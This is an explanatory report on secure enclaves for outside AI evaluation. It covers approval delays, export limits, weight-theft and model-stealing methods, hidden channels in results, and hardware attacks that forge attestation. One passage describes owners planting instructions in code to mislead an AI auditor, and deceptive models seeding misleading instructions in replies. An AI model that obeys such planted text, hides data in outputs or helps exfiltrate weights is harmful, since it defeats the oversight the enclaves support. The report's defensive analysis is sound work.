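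The version of NNsight on PyPI in November 2026 is designed to let researchers write ordinary Python inside an experiment, so a developer should check what the current version allows before relying on the restrictions described in 2024.

### Forty experiments in a row

The London researcher's study of test awareness might take 40 small experiments to reach an answer. In the first, the researcher trains a probe at every tenth layer and finds the strongest signal at layer 40. In the second, the researcher examines the neighbouring layers. Suppressing the signal in the third doesn't stop the model from behaving as if it were being tested, so the researcher uses the fourth to look for another place where the model holds the same information.

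Nobody could have written the fourth program before seeing the third result. Writing programs in advance for every possible result is impractical, because even if each experiment had only two possible results, each calling for a different next step, covering all 40 steps would take 2⁴⁰ − 1 programs, or about 1.1 trillion.

The total delay is the number of approvals multiplied by the time each takes. The table is based on eight-hour days and five-day weeks, and leaves out the time to write and run the experiments.

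| Time per approval | 40 approvals | 6 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 20 hours (2.5 working days) | 3 hours |
| One working day | 40 working days (8 weeks) | 6 working days |
| Two working days | 80 working days (16 weeks) | 12 working days |

Half an hour is close to the 28 minutes the 2024 pilot took with everyone on one call. A 20-hour delay would be annoying but bearable for the researcher. It would be harder on the reviewers, because one person at each organisation would spend 20 hours reading small variations on the same program.

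Keeping everyone on a call would also be difficult because nine-to-five office hours in London and San Francisco do not overlap. If the developer's staff reviewed each program while the researcher was at home, the study would advance by one experiment a day and take eight weeks.

At two days per approval, the study would take 16 weeks, far longer than outside evaluators normally get. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 business days for an evaluation, but 20 days would be enough for only ten of the 40 experiments, and one week would be enough for two.

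The best remedy is to approve related experiments together. OpenMined's documentation shows how to write a rule that lets the same code run up to an agreed number of times. The researcher could submit one program that takes the layer, the prompts and the size of the change as inputs. If this program covered 35 of the 40 experiments and the other five each needed new code, the study would need six approvals. At two working days each, these would take 12 days instead of 80. However, the reviewers would have to consider what 35 sets of results could reveal together, which is harder than judging one.

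Automatic approval would help less. OpenMined's *Syft Reviewer Allowlist* accepts jobs that exactly match code the owner has already approved, but most of the programs in this study differ. It can also accept any job from a trusted sender, but this removes the review along with the delay and leaves the developer with roughly the protection of a remote desktop.

Manual red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, has a similar problem. A tester reads the model's refusal, guesses what triggered it and writes the next message accordingly. If reviewers had to approve each message, a conversation of 40 messages would take as long as the 40 experiments. An automated attack would be delayed much less, because one approved program can try thousands of prompts, choosing each by a fixed rule.

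Enclaves are also easier to adapt to manual red-teaming than to interpretability research, because the tester sends new text instead of new code. The enclave could stay open and accept messages that neither the developer nor anyone else reads. Interpretability researchers who submit code for review lack this privacy, because the developer can get a good idea of what they suspect from each program.

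### What researchers said they needed in 2023

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed 12 AI researchers and examined 66 safety papers. Seven researchers, all mainly academics, said access to models helped determine which projects they pursued. One said their lab had "settled on other projects" to avoid access limitations.

The papers Bucknall and Trager reviewed show a similar pattern. Of the 25 on interpretability, 14 used models built by the researchers' own organisations, nine used open models and two used a mixture. None relied entirely on a company's interface. Of the 18 papers by academics on any subject, only one used a model built in-house. These proportions are rough, because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations and added papers that cited them, which probably favoured researchers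 inside such organisations.

Open models were not always an adequate substitute. One researcher wanted to study how a model keeps track of words that a user has replaced with x and y. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open models of the time struggled. The researcher wondered whether it was worth studying how a model does something it can't do reliably. The same difficulty limits how much researchers can learn by rehearsing on a small open model before using an enclave.

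The interviewees disagreed about whether researchers could study a model's internals without seeing them. One thought researchers could map where a model stores information without learning the actual numbers. Another said any such method would reveal the number and size of the model's components. NNsight supports both views, since a researcher can run an experiment remotely and get back only a summary, but needs an outline of the model to write the experiment. A third researcher said that for interpretability "you'd need everything", though this might change.

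Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API", an interface with more functions than the one for paying customers. It would include token probabilities, fine-tuning and sets of related models. They also wanted developers to keep old model versions available so that others could repeat a study. An enclave could help with this, because a hash of the weights would show whether a later study used the same model.

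The study is now three years old, and its account of interpretability is the most outdated part. The interviewees considered the methods too immature for the largest models, and most researchers used small ones. Anthropic has since used probes and steering on Claude Mythos Preview to look for unspoken awareness of being tested. Limited access therefore probably hinders outside researchers more than it did in 2023. Bucknall and Trager asked researchers what access they needed, so the study provides little evidence on whether they would find an enclave pleasant or productive to work in.

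### What happened when people used these systems

The best evidence about daily use comes from a European copy of NDIF. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany from 12 May to 25 June 2025. The organisers accepted 16 of 29 applicants, from seven countries. The researchers used NNsight to study open models on a server with eight GPUs. Most worked with GPT-2 or an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and some used a 70-billion-parameter version.

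The participants rated the system an average of 4.2 out of 5 for getting started and ease of use, and 4.0 for how intuitive it was. About half estimated that it saved them 10–30% of their time, a third estimated 30–50%, and one person reported more than 50%. All of them wanted to keep using it.

Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that relatively few participants gave feedback, and the reported shares are consistent with only six respondents, split three, two and one. People who disliked the system may also have been less likely to reply. The savings probably came largely from the free GPUs, which a researcher with a good cluster would not need.

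The server's records are more informative. Requests rose from a few a day in mid-May to over 700 on one day in late June. That is an average of about 44 for each of the 16 researchers, so the 40 experiments in the London example would be a busy day's work for one researcher. Some requests were probably repeats or corrections, but requiring approval would delay corrections too. At half an hour each, 700 approvals would take 350 hours.

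Participants also complained that downloading activations sometimes took up to 30 minutes and that the server occasionally froze or interrupted a job. They asked for automatic retries, more models and the ability to switch between models during a session. Some wanted to run several steps in one job, such as selecting the most active neurons and then training a probe on them. This would suit a secure environment well, because the large set of activations could stay on the server and only the small final result would have to leave.

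Convenience seems to affect which models researchers study, even when the weights are public. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, although much better open models were available. They suggest this was partly because large models are hard to run. Interpretability methods were also immature, which may explain some of it, but an enclave that is awkward to use could easily push researchers back towards small open models.

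There is less evidence about the approval process. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* draws on interviews and workshops that OpenMined's designer held between 2021 and 2023 with charities, AI companies, policy advisers and academics. The main difficulties were organisational. People were unsure how the system would enforce the agreed rules and what its technical guarantees meant, and reaching agreement took a lot of effort.

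The designer responded with prototypes. One let each organisation see a request's purpose and conditions, negotiate in a chat window, and vote yes or no. Another let researchers run code on mock data from the same screen where they would submit it. A third gave non-technical staff a simplified view of a request's progress. These ideas later informed the 2024 pilot, whose participants still complained of too much technical detail. The case study doesn't report how many people were interviewed or measure whether the prototypes saved time, so it is better evidence of what confused people than of how to help them.

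Services for confidential statistics have far more users, and their experience suggests that researchers will accept a long wait if it comes at the beginning. Economists wait about four months to start work in the British service, but can then run analyses without having each one approved. This is another reason for AI hosts to accredit people before a model is ready.

There is almost no direct evidence from researchers who have used an enclave holding a frontier developer's secret weights. The main candidates are the testers of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at AVERI and Singapore AISI, who only sent prompts and read replies. Trask and colleagues report no ratings from the testers and don't list any tests the testers wanted to run but couldn't.

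## Controlling what researchers can take out

A researcher's results have to leave the enclave, and any channel that carries results can also carry pieces of the weights. The simplest protection is to limit how much data the channel carries. At 1 GB a day, a 1 TB weight file would take 1,000 days to copy out.

### What fits in a gigabyte a day

A model that is 8,192 numbers wide and has 64 layers produces 524,288 activations for every token it processes, 8,192 from each layer. At two bytes each, they take up about 1 MB. The raw activations for a million tokens therefore take up about 1 TB, as much as the weights, and a limit of 1 GB a day would let researchers take out the activations for only about 700 words of text each day.

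| Result | Size | Time to leave at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from all 64 layers, one million tokens | 1.05 TB | 2.9 years |
| Activations from one layer, one million tokens | 16 GB | 16 days |
| Text, one million tokens | About 4 MB | 6 minutes |
| One probe score per token, one million tokens | 2 MB | 3 minutes |
| One probe direction | 16 KB | 1.4 seconds |

A study of test awareness might use 2,000 simulated conversations of 1,000 tokens each. The raw activations would come to about 2 TB and take nearly six years to export. But the researcher needs them only to train probes, and can do that inside the enclave. The probes for all layers total 1 MB, and a table of their accuracy takes less than a kilobyte.

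Work that reads activations in bulk therefore has to be done inside the enclave. This includes training probes, averaging activations to build steering vectors and searching for the most active neurons. Researchers can take out accuracy figures, charts and a few examples. The probe can usually stay in the enclave, because it works only on activations from the same model, and a later evaluator could reuse it there.

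The 1,000-day figure is based on a thief taking an exact copy. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a small model to 1.15 bits per weight and recovered almost all of its accuracy with some further training. At that level of compression, a trillion weights would fit in 144 GB, which a thief could take out in 144 days. They also found signs that larger models compress better.

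A slow channel helps mainly by giving the defender time to notice a theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day. At 1% a day, a thief has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of going unnoticed for 1,000 days, but nearly a 1 in 4 chance for 144 days. Smaller copies take less time to steal, so the host should base the limit on the smallest copy worth stealing. Cutting the limit to 100 MB a day would lengthen a 144-day theft to 1,440 days and still let researchers take out 6,000 probe directions a day.

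A single allowance should also cover everyone who might be working together. Ten researchers allowed a gigabyte a day each could take out the whole terabyte in 100 days. The Census Bureau's running total for each project would be a good example to follow.

Anthropic began limiting outbound traffic in May 2025, as one of the security measures it adopted with Claude Opus 4. It called the limits preliminary and hoped to reach rates so low that even an intruder deep in its systems would struggle to remove the weights unnoticed. A developer can lower the limit only so far, because its servers also have to answer customers. Brown and colleagues mention a 2024 proposal to set the limit just high enough to meet customers' demand. A research enclave with a handful of users could have a much lower limit.

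### Small secrets

Results that are N bits long can reveal at most N bits of information about the weights, whatever method the researcher uses. The same limit applies to reconstructing weights from activations. One matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers takes up 134 MB, and the recorded inputs and outputs needed to reconstruct it take up 268 MB. A tight limit on the volume of results therefore slows reconstruction, but not the theft of smaller secrets.

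In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the entire final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, apart from some mathematical ambiguity. They spent less than $20 and had only ordinary customer access. The recovery confirmed that the models were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

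*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) later found that the same kind of output can also hold clues about the structure of the layer beneath. The model's width is itself a design secret. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, note that even the size of the weights or of the code that runs them can be highly sensitive. A developer that wants to keep the width secret should not release a probe direction, because the length of the file reveals it.

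A result can also carry information unrelated to its apparent subject. Suppose a researcher exports 64 accuracy figures with four decimal places each. Code written to leak information could replace the digits with about 850 bits of other data, enough for a short sentence about the model's architecture. Rounding the figures to whole percentages would cut this roughly in half, and the researcher would lose very little. The host can also fix a table's layout in advance so that the order of the rows can't carry a message.

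### Adapters, gradients and text

Fully fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights produces another trillion weights. Researchers often train an adapter instead, a small set of extra numbers that modifies the model while the original weights stay fixed. In a common design, the change to a d × d matrix is the product of a d × r matrix and an r × d matrix, where r is small. Together these hold 2dr numbers. With d = 8,192 and r = 16, that is 262,144 numbers, or 1/256 of the full matrix.

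Adapters for four such matrices in each of the 64 layers would total 134 MB, so a researcher could take them out in a few hours under a limit of 1 GB a day. A reviewer can't tell by reading 67 million numbers whether some of them are copied weights. Testing the adapters would help, but a file can work as promised and still have data hidden in its less significant digits.

An adapter is almost useless without the original model, so the researcher can export the measurements and leave the adapter in the enclave for the host to delete later. This also avoids releasing a file that someone could use to strip the model's safeguards if the weights leaked.

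Gradients differ greatly in size depending on what they measure. A gradient covering every weight would take up about 2 TB at two bytes per number, so researchers could never take it out under the limit. A gradient for one input token is only 16 KB, and the limit would allow tens of thousands of them a day. Researchers can run attacks that use gradients inside the enclave and take out only the inputs the attacks find, after someone has considered whether those inputs would also work against the public product.

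Text is the easiest export for a person to read, but a reader can't be sure it contains no hidden message. If a model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, each choice can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a million tokens could hide at most about 2 MB. That is far too small to hold the weights, but it could easily hold a description of how the developer built them.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who has taken over a developer's server and smuggles weights out in its replies. It proposes checking that each reply came from the stated model running correctly. An attacker hides data by choosing among possible replies, but once the prompt, the weights and the random numbers are fixed, an honest server could have given very few. The paper derives a bound on how much an attacker could hide in the choice that remains. A host could apply the same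 idea to a research enclave by having a trusted program repeat some of the runs.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a separate device at the edge of a computing cluster. The device would record traffic for later checks and process outgoing data to remove the variation needed to hide messages in it. The paper gives a design specification and estimates the storage required, but the device has yet to be shown to work in practice.

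None of this stops a rival from training a model on honest replies. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft for internet engineers, accepts that anyone entitled to collect ordinary responses may use them as training material, and focuses on information with stricter release rules. For a research enclave, the most important example is probably the raw chain of thought, which an evaluator could often read and score inside the enclave.

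### Checking results before release

Statistical agencies have begun to automate parts of output checking. SACRO, a British project, developed software that checks tables and regressions as researchers produce them. It flags problems, such as a table cell that describes too few people, for a human checker, who makes the decision. Researchers can fix obvious problems at once, which should save time for both them and the checker.

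GRAIMATTER, another British project, dealt with trained models leaving secure health-data environments, the kind of export that ONS forbids. It recommended that researchers plan for the export from the start and that staff run simulated attacks on a model before releasing it.

Some of the usual statistical safeguards don't work for weights. A statistical agency can protect people by publishing averages over large groups. But if a step in a model multiplies its input by a matrix W, the average output equals W times the average input, so a set of precise averages can reveal W just as individual activations can. A rule that every exported figure must summarise at least ten texts might therefore do almost nothing to protect the weights.

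GRAIMATTER's simulated attacks are a more useful precedent. Before releasing a probe or a set of averages, the host could run known reconstruction methods on it inside the enclave and compare the result with the real weights. The host can measure the leak more accurately than an outside attacker can, because the attacker doesn't have the real weights for comparison. The check would miss unpublished methods, and it has to cover the new file together with everything the project has already released.

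*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, includes such checks in a larger design. The model runs on confidential-computing hardware, and a standard interface gives the evaluator useful signals from inside the model without exposing the raw parameters. Everything the evaluator wants to take out passes through a "governed egress pipeline" meant to bound the risk of extraction. The paper also gives a formal threat model and three ways to deploy the system, each dividing trust differently among the participants.

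The simplest such bound comes from counting the possible results. A result with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, and k such results carry at most k log₂ N bits. For example, a thousand scores from 0 to 100 carry at most 6,700 bits, or about 830 bytes. The calculation needs no assumptions about how the evaluator chose the experiments, so it is much more dependable than a list of forbidden techniques.

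The bound holds only if nothing leaves by another route. If an evaluator can see how long a job took, code inside the enclave can send a message by finishing early or late. The bound also counts every bit equally. A developer might release a thousand harmless scores but object strongly to a single bit that reveals whether it uses a particular training method, so someone still has to judge what each result means.

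Ordinary hardware enclaves don't supply this kind of pipeline. According to *Sharing is caring* (2026), existing designs neither limit what may leave an enclave nor include that limit in the attestation. Builders of a research environment have to write the limit into their own software and make sure the attestation covers it. Otherwise the developer could verify the whole evaluation program and still not know what the next program does with its output.

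The ICML paper describes confidential computing as ready for production use, but says its own interface for studying the model still has to be built and tested. The idea had already appeared in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), which examined how outsiders could securely study general-purpose models in more depth than black-box tests allow.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, designed a similar environment that lets evaluators capture activations, steer the model, calculate input gradients and study how the model routes work among its specialised parts. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil sells an enclave platform, report that Pour Demain has demonstrated its access controls on that platform, along with vllm-lens, a research tool from UK AISI. The demonstration shows that the tools can run together, but not that the controls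 would stop a determined evaluator from taking out secrets. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) advertised a 16 November presentation of a European pilot, which was still only a proposal at the time.

### Letting an AI give the verdict

The tightest limit on output is to release only an answer. An AI auditor could read the secret material inside the enclave, reason about it at length and tell the outsider only "true" or "false". Rowstron built a prototype of such an auditor for secret source code at ARIA, a British government research agency (*Agentic Witnessing*, 2026).

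The outsider's AI agent breaks a broad question into small ones and sends them to the auditor. The auditor can list, search and read the owner's files, but it may answer only true, false, unsure or error, and a simple filter blocks anything else. With four possible answers, each reply carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80.

Rowstron argues that this makes it infeasible to reconstruct model weights or a 256-bit encryption key. That is true of weights, since extracting a terabyte would take 100 billion sessions, but an evaluator might extract the key in as few as four unless the owner also limits the number of sessions. Forty well-chosen questions could also reveal a model's width, its number of layers and much about its training. To protect this information, the owner would have to restrict the questions as well as the answers.

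The prototype audited the code behind 21 published computer science papers, treating the code as secret. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. Two of the questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the results. When Rowstron deliberately supplied the wrong paper, the answer to both was always no. With the right paper, five answers were not the expected yes, but they seemed correct on inspection.

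The other three questions were only about the code, such as whether it was of production quality. Their answers should not have depended on the paper, yet 18 of the 63 changed when the paper did. Rowstron puts this down to borderline cases and advises people to read the detailed verdict instead of relying on one word. This is sound advice, but it weakens the case for releasing only one word, because a regulator who receives only "true" can't tell whether the case was clear or borderline.

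The experiment also provides little evidence about security. Rowstron's processor lacked the necessary feature, so the enclave was emulated, and the auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview over the internet. A small model running inside the enclave would have kept the files private but been less capable. That trade-off may already be shrinking, since Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, in its tests on Tinfoil's platform.

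A more serious objection is that the auditor has to read files written by the party it is auditing. The owner can plant a comment in the code that tells the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron concedes that any way of keeping such instructions out would make the audit worse, and relies on deterrence instead. Before the audit starts, the owner commits to a hash of every file. Both sides then sign a running log of what the auditor reads, so an owner who cheats leaves signed evidence.

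However, the owner holds most of that evidence. The auditor's full report is encrypted so that only the owner can open it, and an evaluator who has received a false "true" has little reason to ask for it. The threat would be stronger if a regulator could demand the files and reports at random, but in a voluntary audit the owner could refuse.

The same problem would arise if an AI auditor examined another model's behaviour. It would have to read thousands of replies, and a deceptive model could put misleading instructions in them. Probe scores would be safer evidence, because a number can't contain an instruction. Ordinary code could then turn the scores into a verdict using a rule agreed by both sides, and the AI auditor would handle only the questions that need judgement.

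The owner can also mislead an auditor by supplying the wrong files. Rowstron's hashes show that nobody changed the files during the audit, but not that the company uses them. A reader of *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that supplied files are too easy to tamper with and suggested letting the boxed auditor query the data centre directly. Direct queries would make it much harder to fake the files, but they would also expose far more of the company's secrets to the auditor, so the owner would have even more reason to insist on short answers from it.

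## Whom the hardware asks its users to trust

Software inside the enclave limits what researchers can take out, so those limits protect the weights only as long as the enclave works. Whether it works depends on several companies whose honesty and competence the developer and evaluator mostly can't check for themselves.

| What users assume | Who could break it | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|
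| The chip maker keeps its keys secret and its closed firmware is sound | The maker, a thief on its staff, a government that can compel it, or anyone who finds a flaw | Probably not, because a report signed with a stolen key looks genuine |
| The GPU maker's keys and firmware are sound | An insider at the GPU maker, or a host that finds a way to switch on debugging features | Probably not, since much of the design is secret |
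| The attestation service gives honest verdicts | Whoever runs it or breaks into it | Yes, if the user also checks the chip's signed report independently |
| The cloud operator guards its machines | Technicians, intruders, or people who handle the hardware before delivery | The remote user wouldn't, but the operator might find a strange device or an unexplained shutdown |
| The software inside doesn't leak | Anyone who wrote part of it or can alter the build | Perhaps, if people can read the source and reproduce the build |
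| The parties don't collude | Above all, the host and the chip maker together | Almost certainly not |

Collusion between the chip maker and the host matters because each has something the other lacks. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) says that the chip maker knows each chip's signing key or the secret it is derived from, so a dishonest maker could sign a report for an enclave that doesn't exist. To use that report against a developer, the maker would also have to get between the developer and the real machine, where the host already is.

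The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, distinguishes four kinds of attacker: another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or its supply chain. Enclaves can help against the customer and the administrator. The vendors exclude physical attacks and dishonest manufacturers from what they promise to stop.

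Even for protection against an administrator, customers may have to rely on software they can't fully verify. ANSSI found that no cloud company's confidential virtual machines let customers check every step of start-up. The cloud company supplies the first firmware to run, often without letting customers review it. It also supplies a virtual TPM, which imitates a security chip in software and records the later steps. Some companies run the virtual TPM outside the enclave. ANSSI warns that a rogue administrator could use such gaps to insert code. Real TPMs have flaws too. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a bug in their reference code that could let a privileged attacker falsify attestations.

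### Three attacks on memory

The processor encrypts an enclave's memory, but the memory sits on separate boards that plug into the motherboard. In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks using an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory board and its slot.

Sakurai traces two of them, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, to the same weakness. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted versions are identical, so an attacker who can see the traffic can recognise repeats without the key. An earlier version of SGX, an Intel feature that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine, did not have this weakness. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that the switch to the weaker encryption came with an increase in protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

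Battering RAM followed BadRAM, an attack that used $10 of equipment against AMD's chips, as SecurityWeek reports. Intel and AMD fixed the flaw BadRAM exploited in software. KU Leuven, one of the universities behind both attacks, says that Battering RAM bypasses the strongest defences on the market with only limited physical access to the motherboard. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes a device made from second-hand electronics, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the team extracted a signing key within 45 minutes. Researchers from the same two universities then extended the work to newer machines with TEE.fail.

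| Attack | What it defeated | Equipment cost | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Under €50, according to KU Leuven | Intel's keys open to attack; AMD's chip vouched for a tampered machine |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek | Intel key extracted |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory; NVIDIA's GPU protection indirectly | Under $1,000, according to Chuang and colleagues | Intel key extracted; on AMD, the team took other signing keys from inside a virtual machine |

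The AMD result for Battering RAM comes from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025).

TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for AI work, because TDX and SEV-SNP protect the virtual machines in which people run large models. Chuang and colleagues took the Intel key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, which let them sign any report they liked. They also passed off an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, then ran GPU work without protection while every check succeeded. The GPT-2 and Gemini pilots ran on this kind of hardware, so such attacks threaten both designs, though nothing suggests that anyone attacked the pilots.

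Earlier research had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, using tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated test instruments. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel. The kernel requirement would be an obstacle for someone with only physical access, such as a cleaner, but a dishonest host already controls the operating system.

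### What the chip makers replied

Intel (2025) declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It said its memory encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection" against physical attackers, as it had stated in 2021. An optional integrity check on its newer processors can help against Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), its response to the attack of that name, Intel named its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms affected and left its position unchanged. AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

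This reply matches what both companies had already published, and a user who read the technical documents had fair warning. But it doesn't help a developer who wanted an enclave because someone else would own the machine. A repair is also unlikely soon. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update, the usual way of correcting a processor after sale, can't change the encryption engine.

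In August 2026, AMD disclosed another physical attack that researchers had found on its server chips. According to AMD's notice, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), the attack could let an attacker run any code on the AMD Security Processor, the small built-in processor that creates the attestation reports. It affects EPYC chips from the 7003 series to the 9005 series. AMD again said physical access was outside its threat model, but this time it issued fixes anyway, starting in November 2025. In the notice, AMD doesn't give the cost of the equipment or say whether the attack exposed attestation keys.

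### When the host is the adversary

If a developer sends its weights to a data centre run by a company it doesn't trust, the company's staff can open the servers whenever they like without anyone outside seeing. With a $1,000 device, they could then steal a file that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote an industry definition under which confidential computing should make attacks by the machine's owner economically unviable. They published that in June 2025, before the three attacks, and confidential computing no longer meets that definition for a frontier model.

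If the developer owns the machine, a memory attack would give it only its own weights, so physical attacks hardly matter for the weights, provided the developer keeps other people out of the building. The evaluator's test questions are still at risk, because the developer could forge a report, receive the questions outside any enclave and read them. AVERI and Singapore AISI faced this risk when Google hosted Gemini.

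If the evaluator owns the machine, the weights are at risk instead. A government institute that ran a developer's model in its own building could keep its questions private, but the developer would have to trust the institute's staff, who would have physical access to the memory slots.

A corrupt employee of a cloud company could buy a server, extract its key at home, and use the key to present a fake enclave when the developer connects. The machine in the data centre that the developer thinks it is using would show no signs of tampering, because the attack doesn't require touching it.

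Sakurai's design deals with this substitution. Every processor of the relevant kinds has a unique identifier, and the organisation that owns the machines signs a certificate for each one. The developer checks this certificate as well as the usual report, so a key stolen from a server the organisation doesn't own fails because that server's processor has no such certificate. In a prototype, the extra check took about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD lets registered cloud companies sign reports with a key tied to the company.

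These schemes are worth using because they limit the possible attackers to people who can reach particular machines. However, they identify the organisation that manages a machine without showing whether it is honest. Sakurai also explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own servers, so someone who adopts an enclave to avoid trusting the host must still trust the host's physical security.

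### Patches and revocation

When researchers find a flaw in firmware, the chip maker releases a corrected version with a higher version number. The attestation report includes this number, so the developer can refuse to send keys to a machine that hasn't installed the update. AMD (2026) lists these numbers next to the fixes in its security bulletins.

Getting the details right is tedious. After the August 2026 notice, for instance, a developer couldn't tell from the boot loader's version number which EPYC 7003 machines were safe, because AMD's update had left it unchanged. A separate bit of platform information indicates the fix.

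A machine running old, flawed firmware must also be unable to claim that it has the new version. AMD handles this with a chain of hashes. Each chip holds a secret root seed, S₂₅₅. In simplified form, the seed for every lower version is the hash of the one above it:

S_{v−1} = H(S_v).

Firmware version v receives only the seed S_v, from which the chip derives the key that signs its reports. The firmware can calculate the seeds for older versions by hashing again, but it can't reverse the hash to get a newer one. An attacker who takes over version 5 should therefore be unable to forge version 6's signatures.

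The scheme fails if anyone gets the root seed. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) recovered the seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP. They did so by running their own code on outdated firmware, using a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. With the seed, they could forge valid reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD hadn't released yet.

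The attack needs only software, so guards at the data centre wouldn't stop an administrator from carrying it out remotely. AMD says SEV-SNP can prevent this kind of attack. Yet AMD replied that it didn't believe any action was necessary, because the attacker must first exploit the older flaw. This is a weak answer, since versioned keys are meant to keep a flaw in old firmware from endangering newer versions. The attack shows that a claim to be fully patched can be forged, though developers can avoid the problem by refusing to release weights to Milan chips.

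When a key leaks, the chip's maker can revoke the matching certificate. The maker publishes a list of revoked certificates, and verifiers reject any chip whose certificate is on it. Someone first has to report the theft, and the maker may take time to act. Under Sakurai's scheme, the machine's owner can withdraw its own certificate sooner. Neither method helps if nobody knows about the theft. Revocation also can't bring back weights that a developer has already sent to a fake enclave.

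### Learning from patterns

Someone who can't read an enclave's memory may still learn a lot by observing how the enclave runs. These clues, called side channels, include how long a calculation takes, how much power it draws, which parts of memory it touches and when the encrypted contents change.

In May 2026, researchers described TDXRay, a tool that lets a host trace the memory accesses of a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. AMD's bulletin *TDXRay* says that the techniques belong to a known category outside SEV-SNP's threat model, and advises programmers to use constant-time algorithms. These do the same operations in the same order whatever the secret is, so the pattern of memory accesses reveals nothing about it. That advice works well for a short encryption routine, but it would be much harder to apply to all the software that runs a large model.

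Side channels can expose both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by observing changes in encrypted memory, and Shen and Qin cite a later attack, CipherSteal, that stole the inputs to a neural network. Copying a trillion weights this way would presumably take a very long time, and most of a large model's weights are in GPU memory during the run, not the processor's memory. A thief would do better to steal the 32-byte key that decrypts the weight file, since the encrypted file may be in ordinary cloud storage.

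AMD's recent processors stop the host's software from reading encrypted memory, which should block many of these attacks. But TEE.fail bypassed this protection by reading the encrypted data from the wires between the processor and memory. It recovered signing keys from a widely used encryption library, even though the library's code was constant-time. A developer that doesn't trust the host's technicians therefore can't rely on careful programming alone.

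### ANSSI's advice and the vendors' claims

ANSSI published its position on 1 October 2025, four weeks before the notices about TEE.fail. It says confidential computing is "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. It advises anyone who distrusts a cloud company to that degree to choose another or use dedicated hardware in a controlled place. ANSSI still recommends turning confidential computing on, because it makes many attacks harder, and encourages people to use it on their own dedicated machines.

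Commercial providers often present confidential computing as equivalent to running the work on your own premises, including against physical attack. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, points out that this contradicts the hardware vendors' documents. The agency and the chip makers largely agree on what the hardware does, but ANSSI goes further in its warnings about software attacks. It argues that researchers have regularly circumvented the protections for ten years and that users should plan for it to happen again.

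It also notes that none of the main platforms had undergone evaluation under Common Criteria, the international process for certifying security products. Users have to rely on the makers' documentation and on whatever independent researchers find.

ANSSI's caution seems right for model weights, because an attack on a frontier developer's weights would be the targeted, active kind ANSSI describes, by someone with plenty of money and patience. Its advice would be excessive for a test whose questions are only moderately sensitive, where the main worry is accidental logging.

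### If the signatures themselves fail

So far, attackers have had to steal a key from a chip or find a way around it. A mathematical breakthrough could let them calculate the key instead. Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed this among the risks to confidential inference in 2025, and it has since become less hypothetical.

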